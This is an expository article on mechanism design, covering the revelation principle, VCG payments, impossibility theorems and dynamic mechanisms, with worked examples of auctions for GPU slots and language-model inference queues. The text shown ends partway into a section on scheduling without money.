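# Mechanism design beyond the static direct mechanism: changing information, no trusted centre, and agents unsure of their preferences

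## What a static direct mechanism is and what it takes for granted

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people, firms or programs, each holding information the others lack, reach a good outcome. It covers auctions, voting rules, tax schedules and protocols for sharing network capacity. Mechanism designers start with a desired outcome and look for rules that would produce it, whereas economists usually take an institution as given and predict what people will do inside it.

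The field dates from two papers by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described an institution as a system for exchanging messages, with a fixed rule that turns every collection of messages into an outcome. In 1972 he asked whether participants have any reason to send honest messages. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics for the theory that grew from this work. Computer scientists took up the theory as the internet spread. As Nisan observes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a network whose parts belong to different owners must route messages and allocate memory among parties with different goals.

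The standard tool of mechanism design is the static direct mechanism, in which everyone reports all their private information once and a trusted centre then decides the outcome. No real market looks quite like that, but theorists rely on it because of a theorem called the revelation principle. Stating the theorem requires a few definitions.

### Messages, types and honest reports

A mechanism is a set of rules that determines which messages agents may send and what outcome and payments result. In a sealed-bid sale of a piano, each bidder's message is a price in an envelope, and the highest bidder gets the piano and pays the price they bid. The designer chooses the rules, and the operator, who may be someone else, carries them out. For example, a ministry might write the rules for a sale of radio frequencies and hire an auction house to conduct it.

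An agent's type is everything it privately knows that matters to the outcome, such as what a piano is worth to a bidder, what a job would cost a contractor, or how long a program needs a computer. In a static direct mechanism, each agent reports its whole type once, truthfully or not, and nothing changes after that. In an indirect mechanism, agents send something other than their full type. For example, an auctioneer who raises the price until only one bidder's hand is still up runs an indirect mechanism, and learns only that the winner would have paid at least the final price.

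Welfare is the sum of the agents' values for the outcome, and an efficient outcome maximizes it. The piano should therefore go to the person who values it most, but the designer does not know who that is, and people may lie if asked. Nisan considers the two obvious payment rules. If the piano is free to whoever names the highest value, everyone names an enormous one. If the winner pays its own bid, a bidder who reports its true value gains nothing by winning, so it bids less, by an amount that depends on its guess about the rivals.

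William Vickrey published a solution in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the piano is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 8, any report above 8 wins the piano at a price of 8, and any report below 8 forgoes a gain of 2. If the best rival bid is 11 instead, only a report above 11 wins, and it wins at a loss. Reporting the true value is best in both cases, so the bidder doesn't need to know which one applies. A mechanism is strategy-proof if honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others do.

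Incentive compatibility is a weaker standard. It requires only that honest reporting be an equilibrium, meaning that honesty is best for each agent as long as the others are honest too. Some authors, Nisan among them, use "incentive compatible" for the stronger property. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example that distinguishes the two. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $100 or $20 to the only buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher, proposes a trade at the price halfway between the two reports.

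Here, a seller whose true value is $0 does better by lying. She expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $30 from telling the truth and 0.5 × 90 = $45 from claiming $80. Myerson's repair makes claiming to be reluctant less profitable. If only one side admits to being eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager side $20. If both admit it, they always trade at $50. The $0 seller now expects 0.5 × (5/6) × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = $33.33 from honesty and 0.5 × (5/6) × 80 = $33.33 from lying. She no longer gains by lying, and neither does the buyer, so the plan is incentive-compatible.

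The mechanism is not strategy-proof, though. If the seller learned before reporting that the buyer had reported $100, he would get $50 by being honest and about $67 by telling the lie. The equilibrium holds only because the mediator takes the two reports separately and in confidence.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, however many rounds, forms and bids it involves, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism produces the same outcome. Several economists found it independently in the 1970s, building on a version by Allan Gibbard. The proof in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) has four steps.

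1. In the chosen equilibrium, an agent of type *t* sends some message *m(t)*, which is the best message it has.
2. Build a new mechanism in which the agent reports only a type. If it reports *t′*, the centre works out *m(t′)* and applies the old rules as though the agent had sent that message.
3. An agent of type *t* who falsely reports *t′* therefore gets exactly what it would have got under the old rules by sending *m(t′)*. That option was open to it before, and it was no better than *m(t)*.
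4. So the lie gains nothing. Everyone reports truthfully, the centre enters the same messages as before, and the same outcome follows.

The centre plays each agent's equilibrium strategy for it. For example, suppose two bidders in a sealed-bid auction each have a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the winner pays its own bid. If one bidder bids half its value, the other wins with a bid of *b* with probability *b*/50. With a value of *v*, its expected profit is (*v* − *b*) × *b*/50, which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore an equilibrium. In the direct version, the bidders report their values and the centre bids half of each reported value. A bidder with a value of 80 would do worse by reporting 60, because the centre would then bid 30 for it instead of its best bid, 40.

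By the revelation principle, any outcome that some mechanism can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by an incentive-compatible direct mechanism. A theorist looking for the best auction can therefore search only these mechanisms, and a proof that none of them achieves some goal shows that no other mechanism does either. Myerson extended the result to agents who take hidden actions and to mechanisms with several stages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) explains that researchers use direct mechanisms to solve the problem, not to describe real institutions, and then translate the solution into something people could use.

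The translation matters because much falls outside the theorem. The direct version may be slow or expensive. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, notes that the principle does not guarantee a direct mechanism that is simple, fast or even computable. With two different items for sale, a bidder's full report contains three numbers, one for each item and one for the pair. With twenty items it contains 1,048,575, and the centre must then find the best way to divide the items. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, turned such objections into a research topic. The centre also has to know enough to compute the equilibrium. For example, it should halve the reported values when there are two bidders with evenly spread values, but multiply them by two thirds when there are three.

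A direct mechanism also gives bidders less privacy. In a rising-price auction, the auctioneer never learns the most the winner would have paid, whereas in the direct version the centre learns it before deciding anything. Myerson's account of the revelation principle starts from a trustworthy mediator who hears everyone confidentially.

The theorem also doesn't make a mechanism easy to play. An honest equilibrium exists, but a person or program still has to recognise that honesty is best, and there may be other equilibria. The Academy's survey cites a finding by Leininger, Linhart and Radner on the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller name prices simultaneously and trade at a price in between if the bid exceeds the ask. They found that this auction has infinitely many equilibria, with welfare ranging from the best attainable down to zero.

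The proof also requires each agent's equilibrium message to depend only on its own type, a condition that textbooks often do not emphasize. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, points out that when each message depends on every agent's type, truthful reporting in the direct version needs a separate proof and sometimes fails.

### The VCG mechanism and two GPU slots

Vickrey's second-price rule has a general form for any number of goods, which carries his name together with those of Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The VCG mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others:

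payment of agent *i* = (the highest total value the others could reach if *i* were absent) − (the total value the others get with *i* present)

Both terms use the values that the other agents reported.

Suppose a computing cluster is selling two slots on GPUs, the chips that run most AI programs. Agent A has a job that needs both slots, so A values the pair at 12 and a single slot at nothing. Agent B values one slot at 7, and agent C values one slot at 4. Giving both slots to A yields welfare of 12, while giving one each to B and C yields 11, so A wins both. A pays 11, the value B and C lose because A takes part, and gains 1. B and C pay nothing.

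| Agent | Honest result | Lie needed to change who wins | What the lie brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wins both slots, pays 11, gains 1 | Report less than 11 for the pair | Loses the slots, gains 0 |
| B | Wins nothing, pays 0 | Report more than 8 | Pays 12 − 4 = 8 for a slot worth 7, loses 1 |
| C | Wins nothing, pays 0 | Report more than 5 | Pays 12 − 7 = 5 for a slot worth 4, loses 1 |

A lie too small to change who wins does not change the liar's gain. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom set out the general argument as a theorem, which also covers every other lie, such as a false claim by A about single slots. An agent's gain equals its own true value for the allocation, plus the reported value of that allocation to the others, minus a number its report cannot affect. The centre maximises the agent's *reported* value plus the others' reported value, so an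 agent that reports honestly makes the centre maximise the agent's own gain. Under weak conditions, VCG is the only direct mechanism that is strategy-proof, always efficient, and leaves losing bidders with nothing to pay or receive.

Sellers hardly ever use this mechanism. Ausubel and Milgrom attribute this partly to its complexity but mostly to how it performs when bidders collude or revenue matters. If B and C agree to report 12 each, their combined 24 beats A's 12, so the centre gives each of them a slot and charges each 12 − 12 = 0. B and C would have lost with honest bids, and the seller's revenue falls from 11 to 0. Revenue can also fall when everyone bids honestly. If C's true value rose from 4 to 12, B and C would win, B would pay 0 and C would pay 5, so the seller would earn 6 less even though demand had risen. These failures arise because one slot is useless to A without the other.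 Ausubel and Milgrom show that none of them occurs when every bidder regards the items as substitutes.

### Three impossibility theorems

The two-slot example gets honesty and efficiency together. Three theorems mark how far that success extends.

Gibbard, in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, studied rules that choose among three or more outcomes when agents may rank those outcomes in any order. They showed that if every outcome can win under some set of reports, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed agent always gets its favourite. Every other such rule sometimes gives an agent a reason to misreport, as when a voter abandons a hopeless favourite for a second choice.

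Designers avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by restricting the problem so that its conditions don't all hold. Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options. Choosing the median ideal point is strategy-proof when each voter has one ideal point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. VCG avoids the theorem in a third way, by using payments in money.

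Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1979 that when the agents' possible values cover a wide enough range, no mechanism is strategy-proof, efficient and budget-balanced in every case. Budget balance means that payments among the agents sum to zero.

If an outside seller owns the GPU slots, A's payment of 11 is revenue. If A, B and C own the cluster jointly, there is no outsider to receive the 11. If they split it equally, B can gain by reporting 7.9 instead of 7, which raises A's payment to 11.9 and B's own share by 0.3. Public projects can have a shortfall instead. Three neighbours value a bridge at 50, 40 and 30, and it costs 100. Under Clarke and Groves's rule, each pays the cost minus what the others reported, so they pay 30, 20 and 10, which leaves the builder 40 short. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a mechanism that balances the budget by requiring only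 incentive compatibility, but some agents would then rather stay out, so participation has to be compulsory.

The third theorem, which Myerson and Satterthwaite published in 1983, concerns one seller and one buyer whose private values are drawn independently from overlapping ranges. No mechanism for trade between them is at once incentive-compatible, efficient, acceptable to both sides and free of outside subsidy.

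Some beneficial trades must fail, and the theory can be used to compute how many. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then at best trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. In Myerson's repaired plan for the $0 or $80 seller, a beneficial trade fails one time in twelve. A designer can choose which property to give up. Aldridge's examples are a rule that sacrifices the least valuable trade, VCG with a subsidy, forced participation, and ordinary bargaining over a price, where nobody expects the other side to be truthful.

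### What the model assumes

These positive and negative results all come from a model that makes strong assumptions. Seven of them matter most when software agents, or people acting through software, take part.

1. There is one round. Agents report, the centre decides, and the matter is closed. If agent D turns up an hour later with a job worth 20 on a single slot, A already holds both, and the VCG calculation made no allowance for D.

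2. Types stay fixed, and each agent knows its own. B is supposed to know that a slot is worth 7 before anyone asks. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, start from the observation that in many settings agents do not know their preferences beforehand. They have to gather and process information to find out, and how much of that to do becomes a strategic choice of its own.

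3. Communication is free, however long the report. Hurwicz's first work on message exchange dealt with the cost of information before it dealt with incentives, and *Computational Mechanism Design*, a textbook chapter, treats the tension among incentives, computation and communication as a central problem for electronic markets. In Aldridge's view AI agents can cheaply report how much weight they put on a few features of a good, but not a complete ranking of everything on offer.

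4. Money counts the same for everyone. Each agent's well-being is its value for the outcome plus or minus the money that changes hands, a form that economists call quasilinear. Nisan describes this as an assumption, though a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances. Suppose A's job is worth 12 but A has only 10 to spend. An honest report produces a bill of 11 that A cannot pay. If A reports 10 to be safe, the slots go to B and C, and welfare falls from 12 to 11.

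5. The participants are a fixed set, and the centre can tell them apart. Let B and C be one firm that values a single slot at 7 and the pair at 11. Bidding honestly under its own name, it loses to A. If it registers twice and bids 12 under each name, it takes both slots for nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom give the same trick for radio licences. It needs no accomplice, so being strategy-proof against single agents protects nobody once a single agent can pose as two.

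6. The operator is honest and has commitment, the ability to bind itself to rules it may later wish to change. An operator who has read A's report of 12 could invent a bidder offering 11.90 for the pair and collect 11.90 instead of 11. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) considers whether such a fake bid differs from an ordinary reserve price, the minimum that a seller announces in advance. The answer depends on when the seller can enter the bid and what it knows by then. Even without fake bids, an operator free to change its mind could refuse to sell at 11 and demand 12. If A expects either move, it has good reason not to report 12 in the first place.

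7. Agents only report, and the centre does the acting. The centre hands over the slots, and what the winner does with them is no part of the problem. Myerson distinguishes two things that a social plan may need from people: honesty about what they know, and obedience in what they do when nobody can watch. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. His general version of the revelation principle handles both, but there the centre can only recommend an action, and each agent must find it worthwhile to comply. An agent that wins a slot by promising to run medical research on it can run something else.

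## Selling computing time when jobs arrive and change

A company that runs a large language model for paying customers sometimes receives more requests than its chips can handle and must decide which to process first. Most large providers do this with two or three service tiers at fixed prices. The tiers are crude, because two customers in the fast tier get the same treatment even if a minute's delay costs one of them a hundred times as much as the other. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) designed a VCG auction for places in the queue instead. Customers do best by bidding honestly within a single batch of waiting requests, but when batches follow one another, they can gain by choosing when to bid, so the seller can no longer rely on the static theory.

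### An auction for places in the queue

Before a language model answers a request, it processes the prompt and stores the results in a key-value cache. If two prompts begin with the same long contract, the server can process the contract once and use the result for both. The cache is small, so this works best when the server handles the two requests one after the other. A server that took requests strictly in order of their bids would often separate such requests and have to process the contract again.

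Harris and colleagues therefore allow only schedules that keep requests with the same opening together. They arrange the batch as a tree in which requests share a branch until their prompts differ, and the server finishes one branch before starting the next. Bids determine only the order of branches at each fork. Each customer states how much it would pay to move a request from the back of the batch to the front. The auction treats value as rising evenly between those positions, so a request ahead of half the others gets half its stated value.

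At every fork, the best permitted schedule takes the branch with the highest average bid first. Suppose A and B are neighbouring branches. Putting A first moves each of its requests ahead of every request in B, which adds A's total bids times B's number of requests. Putting B first adds B's total bids times A's number of requests. The first amount is larger exactly when A has the higher average bid.

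Suppose three customers send one request each. P and Q ask about the same contract, and R asks about something else. Going first is worth 9 to P, 1 to Q and 6 to R. The average for P and Q is 5, so R goes first.

| Request | Value of the front place | Position | Value received | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 6 | First | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| P | 9 | Second | 4.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |

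The payments follow the VCG formula. If R had bid nothing, P and Q would have gone first and second and received 9.50 between them. With R first, they receive 4.50, so R pays the difference of 5. P could go ahead of R by bidding more than 11, but it would then pay 6 for first place and gain 3 instead of 4.

VCG usually compares the outcome with one in which the agent is absent, but here removing a request would shorten the queue. P and R together receive 10.50 with Q behind them, but would receive only 9 in a queue of two with P at the front and R at the back. The usual formula would therefore pay Q 1.50 for joining the queue. Harris and colleagues instead keep the request in the tree and set its bid to zero, which removes this payment and preserves the argument for honesty.

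Keeping branches together can reduce welfare. The auction's order produces a welfare of 10.50, while the order P, R, Q would have produced 12. The loss is never more than half of the highest possible welfare, because the reverse of any permitted schedule is also permitted. A request's priorities in the two schedules add up to one, so the two welfares add up to the sum of all the values, and the better schedule yields at least half of that sum.

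The tests used a single Nvidia H100 chip running a model with 32 billion parameters, with 1,024 requests waiting. Compared with a schedule that kept branches together but ignored bids, the auction raised welfare by 12 to 18.6% when values were drawn independently, and by up to 100% when they were not. Cache use and waiting times barely changed. Sorting purely by bid gave about a quarter more welfare than the auction but made the average wait up to 12 times longer. In batches of 32, the auction raised welfare by only 1% over the schedule that ignored bids. When everything fitted in the cache, keeping branches together reduced welfare by 20% and saved no time.

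These experiments used artificial values and honest bids, so they measure the schedule's value when customers bid honestly. The argument that customers will bid honestly relies on the VCG theorem, which applies to one batch at a time. Harris and colleagues treat the requests in each batch as given. They consider customers who must spread a budget over many batches, a problem that also arises on a larger scale in advertising auctions, but not customers who hold back a request to get a better price.

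### When one batch follows another

A small example shows why a buyer can gain by waiting to bid. A provider sells one slot in each of two periods by a second-price auction, which is VCG for a single item. A slot is worth 100 to A and 80 to B, and both can use it in either period. C arrives in the second period and values a slot at 60.

If everyone bids honestly on arrival, A wins the first slot and pays 80, and B wins the second and pays 60. If A instead hides until the second period, B takes the first slot unopposed and pays nothing, and A beats C and pays 60. A saves 20, and the provider's revenue falls from 140 to 60. If A and B both waited, the first slot would go unused. A could also get the lower price without hiding, by bidding 70 in the first period and losing to B. Each auction is strategy-proof on its own, but the sequence is not, because the price of the first slot fails to reflect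 the chance to win the second.

*Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) gives a parallel example in which hockey fans bid for tickets on successive days. The remedy is to charge each agent for its effect on the whole schedule. If A were absent, B and C would take the two slots and receive 140 in total. With A present, B receives 80 and C receives nothing. A's charge is therefore 140 − 80 = 60.

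| What A does | Price in repeated second-price auctions | Price for A's effect on the whole schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Bids at once | 80 | 60 |
| Hides until the second period | 60 | 60 |

A no longer gains by hiding. B also pays 60, because A and C would receive a total of 160 without B, but A receives 100 and C receives nothing with B.

The provider can't work out this charge in the first period because C has not arrived yet, but it can send the bill later. Parkes and colleagues describe an auction that gives each slot to the highest bidder present and, when a winner's stay ends, charges it the lowest bid that would have won it a slot at any time during that stay. For both A and B that is 60. Arriving late or leaving early can only remove chances to win at a low price, so neither helps. An agent might still claim it can wait longer than it can, and the ticket seller prevents this by handing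 over the ticket only at the departure time the buyer reported. A computing provider would have to hold back the finished results in the same way, which customers might not accept.

### Reporting in every period

Late billing works when each agent wants one item and knows its value on arrival. But many computing jobs change after they arrive. A training run fails, a deadline moves, or an early result makes the next experiment more valuable. An agent's second-period type may therefore not exist yet in the first period, so the mechanism has to take reports repeatedly.

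Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) provided the framework, in which a central mediator communicates with the agents at every stage. The revelation principle carries over by the same simulation argument as in the static case, except that the mediator asks each agent for new information every period and combines it with the agent's earlier reports to work out the message the agent would have sent.

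An agent that lies in the first period may want to lie again in the second to exploit the false impression it has created, so the designer has to rule out plans of deception that span several periods. Myerson's basic equilibrium requires that nobody expects, at the start, to gain by manipulating reports or actions. His stricter version requires that nobody expects to gain even after events that should have had zero probability. The revelation principle can fail under sequential equilibrium, another common standard, when agents both hold private information and take hidden actions, but it holds when agents only make reports.

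The centre must also decide how much to tell agents about one another's reports. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) point out in *Dynamic Mechanism Design* that telling agents less makes it easier to get honest reports. An agent who doesn't know the others' reports can't tailor a lie to them, and so has to find one that is beneficial on average.

All this assumes that the centre can commit to future decisions. In *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014) studied a seller who offers a buyer one item today and another later, but can't make a binding contract for the later sale. They proved that the most profitable procedure can require at least three rounds of communication on the first day, so a procedure that uses a single honest report can't always match it. If the buyer reveals everything at once, the seller can use that information against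 the buyer later.

### Agents who arrive and leave

Parkes and Singh (2003), in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, considered agents who come and go and can lie about their values and their arrival and departure times. They treated the centre's task as a Markov decision process, in which a decision maker observes the current state and chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. The centre needs a probabilistic model of who is likely to arrive and what they will want. It uses this model to find the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) with the highest expected total value.

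When an agent arrives, its expected charge equals the loss its presence is expected to cause the others over time. Suppose the provider knows only that C's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 80. A's presence is then expected to cause C a loss of 60, so the provider can charge A 60 in the first period without waiting for C. On these terms, A can't expect to gain by lying or hiding.

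This mechanism handles far more complicated demands than single slots, but its guarantee is weaker than VCG's. If C's value is in fact always 40, A can wait until the second period and pay 40. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium only if the provider's model is right and the other agents, including those yet to arrive, are honest too.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Parkes and Singh's agents know their types when they arrive, but repeated second-price auctions also fail when agents learn their types over time. Suppose two customers bid each day to run an experimental tool that either works, which is worth 1, or doesn't. One has evidence equivalent to 100 trials and expects the tool to work 55% of the time. The other has evidence equivalent to only four trials and expects 50%, though its true success rate with the tool might be 80%. If both bid their expected values, the second customer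 always loses and never learns its true rate. It may do better to bid 0.60 today, at an expected loss, for what it could learn.

Bergemann and Välimäki published a mechanism for changing types in 2010, the dynamic pivot mechanism. In each period every agent reports its current type, and the centre takes the decision that maximizes expected total value from then on. The payments rest on three quantities:

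- *W* is the highest expected total of everyone's values, from today onwards, with later values discounted by a factor δ per period.
- *W*₋ᵢ is the same total when agent *i* doesn't exist.
- *M*ᵢ = *W* − *W*₋ᵢ is the agent's marginal contribution, the amount that its presence adds.

In static VCG, each agent's gain equals its marginal contribution. The dynamic version preserves this property at every date, which means that the agent must receive its contribution in instalments. Bergemann and Välimäki call today's instalment the flow marginal contribution:

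*m*ᵢ(today) = *M*ᵢ(today) − δ × expected *M*ᵢ(tomorrow)

The agent already gets some value *v*ᵢ from today's decision, so the centre charges it *v*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ. Writing out *W* and *W*₋ᵢ in this expression and cancelling terms gives the payment:

payment of agent *i* today = (what the others would get today if *i* were absent − what they do get today) + δ × (what the others could expect from tomorrow on if today's decision had ignored *i* − what they can expect from tomorrow on after the actual decision)

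Both expectations in the second bracket exclude *i* from tomorrow onward. The first bracket is the ordinary VCG charge. The second is the charge to *i* for the lasting effects of today's decision, such as a slot that is no longer available.

To check that honesty is best, suppose that an agent's report today leads the centre to take some decision *x*, and that everyone is honest afterwards. The agent receives its value from *x*, makes the payment above, and can expect its marginal contribution tomorrow. When these are added up, the others' future values cancel, and what remains is

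(everyone's value from *x* today + δ × expected *W* tomorrow after *x*) − *W*₋ᵢ(today)

The agent's report can't affect the last term. The part in brackets is the total welfare that follows from choosing *x*, evaluated at the agent's true type. The centre chooses the best *x* for the reported types, so an honest report makes the centre maximize the agent's payoff.

An example adapted from Bergemann and Välimäki illustrates the payments. One slot can be used either today or tomorrow, and value received tomorrow is multiplied by 0.9. A values the slot at 60 on either day. B is waiting for a test result that will make the slot worth 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Allocating the slot today yields at most 60. Waiting yields 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 72, so the centre waits.

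Both agents pay today, although neither receives the slot. Without A, B could have taken the slot at once for an expected value of 50. Waiting a day reduces that by a tenth, so A pays 5. By the same reasoning, B pays 6 for delaying A. Tomorrow, if B's test succeeds, B takes the slot and pays 60. If it fails, A takes the slot and pays nothing more. Each agent's expected payoff equals what its presence adds to expected welfare, which is 72 with both agents, 50 with B alone and 60 with A alone. A expects −5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 22, and B expects −6 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 12.

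The two customers with the experimental tool no longer need to overbid, because the centre counts the value of learning when it chooses between them. The winner pays the loser's expected value for that day. With three customers, the winner pays more than the higher of the two losers' expected values, because the losers could have taken turns and learned which of them benefits more.

The mechanism can also coordinate how agents find out what a slot is worth. Parkes and colleagues describe an auction by Cavallo and Parkes in which the centre tells agents when to investigate their own values. In one example, an agent who has not yet found any use for the item first pays 2.775 to investigate while the other agent waits. If it finds a use worth 40, it gets the item and pays a further 11.1. The payments give each agent a reason to investigate when asked and report what it finds, rather than pretend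 its costs are high so that others investigate first.

Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, shows that a designer has little freedom in choosing the payments. In an efficient mechanism of this kind, honest reporting can be the best response to the others' honest reports, whatever their current types, only if each agent's expected total payment equals an amount that the agent's own report can't affect, minus the others' expected total value. The dynamic pivot mechanism's payments have this form. The honesty condition is called periodic ex-post incentive compatibility. An agent who could see everyone's current type would still report honestly, but one who could see future information might not. Static VCG doesn't need that qualification because it has only one period.

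### Making the payments balance

The dynamic pivot mechanism, like static VCG, doesn't balance its budget, so it doesn't suit a group of laboratories that own a cluster jointly. In 2013, Susan Athey and Ilya Segal published a budget-balanced mechanism for agents whose types change.

Their starting point is a simple but expensive scheme in which the centre pays each agent an amount equal to the others' total welfare. Each agent then ends up with the whole group's welfare, so each wants to maximize it. In the two-slot example, A would receive B's 80, B would receive A's 100, and C, who gets no slot, would receive 180. The centre would pay out 360 for an allocation worth 180. With *n* agents, the payments always total *n* − 1 times the group's welfare.

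In the static case, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet solved this by paying each agent the effect of its report on the others, averaged over what the others might report. The other agents can fund that payment without distorting their own reports, because those reports don't change it. This fails when reports arrive over time. By the second period, an agent has seen the others' earlier reports and can predict their types better than before. A payment based on the original averages then no longer matches the effect the agent expects its report to have.

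Athey and Segal pay agents for changes in expectations instead. When agent *i* makes a new report, the centre calculates

γᵢ = (the others' expected total value given *i*'s new report) − (the others' expected total value given everyone's previous reports)

Agent *i* receives γᵢ, and the other agents each pay an equal share of it, so the budget balances in each period. Agent *i* has reason to be honest because it receives exactly what its news is worth to the others, on top of its own value. Paying these shares gives an agent no reason to distort its own reports. When the others report honestly, the changes caused by their news average out to zero, so an agent can expect its share of the payments to them to be zero whatever it has reported.

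In *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Csóka (2021) shows that this equilibrium is fragile with three or more agents. In his example, a group must accept or reject a project at the end of two rounds. Accepting it costs Green 6. Blue and Red each gain 4 from it if their own type turns out high and 1 if it turns out low, and the two types are equally likely. Accepting is efficient only if both Blue and Red have high types. In each round, Blue and Red each report the probability that their own type will be high.

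If both types are high, a yes would leave everyone but Blue worse off by a total of 2, so whenever Blue lowers its reported probability, it receives 2 × Red's previous report × the reduction. In effect, Blue trades probability at a price set by Red's last report. If both claim a probability of zero in the first round, each collects 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The price is then zero, so in the second round both can claim to be certainly high at no cost, and the group always says yes. Blue and Red can each expect between 2.75 and 3, compared with 1 from reporting honestly. Green loses at least 6 instead of an expected 1.50, and expected welfare falls from 0.50 to −1.

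Blue and Red don't have to conspire. Once Red has reported zero, Blue loses nothing by reporting one in the next round and may gain. If Blue expects Red to reason the same way, Blue has a positive reason to join in. In a longer game they can repeat the cycle and collect 2 each time.

In Csóka's repair, the centre processes reports one at a time, using everyone else's latest report, and the other agents pay for any gain a report brings them and are compensated for any loss. If Blue's news raises Red's expected value by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Red pays 15, Green receives 5 and Blue receives the remaining 10. This rule guarantees an honest agent a certain expected payoff whatever the others do, even if they all collude, and these guaranteed payoffs add up to the best attainable welfare. The agents' initial types still have to be public.

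### Where the conditions fail

The efficient mechanisms above rely on assumptions that are harder to satisfy over time than in a single round, including that types are private and independent. Two laboratories waiting for the same dataset will both find their jobs more valuable on the day it appears. Blue then knows more about Red's next report than it could learn from Red's last one, which is the advantage it needs to trade profitably in Csóka's example. Csóka proves that even a small amount of such knowledge can leave the balanced mechanism with no equilibrium close to honesty. Paying each agent the others' welfare still works when types are correlated, as Bergemann and Välimäki note, but it runs a deficit that somebody has to cover.

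The centre and the agents must also share a correct model of how types evolve, because the dynamic pivot mechanism uses the model's probabilities to choose the best decision and set the payments. Static VCG needs no such model because it uses only the reported values. If the centre thinks that B's test succeeds half the time when the real rate is one in ten, it delays A unnecessarily and also charges A. Keeping agents honest while the centre is still learning its model is one of the main open challenges that Parkes and colleagues list.

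Agents may also be free to leave. The dynamic pivot mechanism gives them no reason to, because an agent who stays can always expect its marginal contribution, which is never negative. The balanced mechanism can't guarantee in general that staying is worthwhile, because that would contradict the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which also applies to trade over time. A laboratory that owes the others money after bad news may prefer to withdraw, so the group needs a contract that binds its members in advance.

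Even when all these conditions hold, the centre has to compute the best policy. With ten customers who can each be in ten states, there are ten billion combinations to plan for. When only one agent is active at a time and only the active agent's type changes, as with the experimental tool, the centre can calculate a score for each agent separately and pick the highest. Most scheduling problems lack this structure, so planners use approximations. The argument for honesty then fails, because it depends on the centre choosing the best decision for the reported types. An agent who spots a mistake in the approximate schedule may lie to correct it.

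The simpler rule of charging the lowest winning bid works only if asking for more never improves an agent's chances. Another example from Parkes and colleagues, put here in terms of slots, violates this condition. A provider has three slots to sell over two periods. One customer offers 50 for two slots now, and D offers 90 for one slot in either period. With probability below one quarter, a third customer will arrive later and offer 200 for one slot. The best plan sells two slots now and keeps the third for D or the newcomer, so D loses if the newcomer appears. If D claims to need two slots, the best plan sells nothing now, and D wins either way. Charging D for its effect on the others would deter this lie, because D would pay for the sale worth 50 that it blocked. Parkes and colleagues describe a method that cancels allocations that violate the condition, but this reduces welfare somewhat.

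Finding the best rules is even harder when the designer wants to maximize its own payoff rather than welfare. Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that even with one buyer and two items, one sold today and one later, finding the most profitable plan without randomization is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. If the seller can randomize, a fast method exists for a fixed number of buyers and periods.

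Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, asked whether a computer could design the rules from scratch. The program takes a list of possible states, actions, values and probabilities for one agent, and finds the mechanism that is best for the designer. This is feasible when the number of periods is small and fixed. For long horizons, even guaranteeing slightly more than seven eighths of the best payoff is NP-hard, because good rules may have to depend on the past. If nobody lies, the designer can base each decision on the current state and date alone. With a strategic agent, rules that ignore the past can do arbitrarily worse than rules that use it, because the designer motivates honesty today through its later decisions. The problem is easier when the agent cares only about the present, since the computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of periods.

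### Scheduling without money

Universities and companies often don't want to charge their own teams for computing time. Asking each team to rate its jobs from 1 to 10 doesn't work, because every team would report 10. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a mechanism that uses virtual debt accounts instead of payments.

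In this model, a fixed number of laboratories share a server that runs one job per period. Each laboratory gets one new job per period, whose value comes from a distribution that only the laboratory knows. A waiting job expires with the same probability each period. The benchmark for each laboratory is its ideal utility, the value it would get from an equal share of the server if it could always use that share for its best jobs. With ten laboratories, this is the value of completing the most valuable tenth of its jobs.

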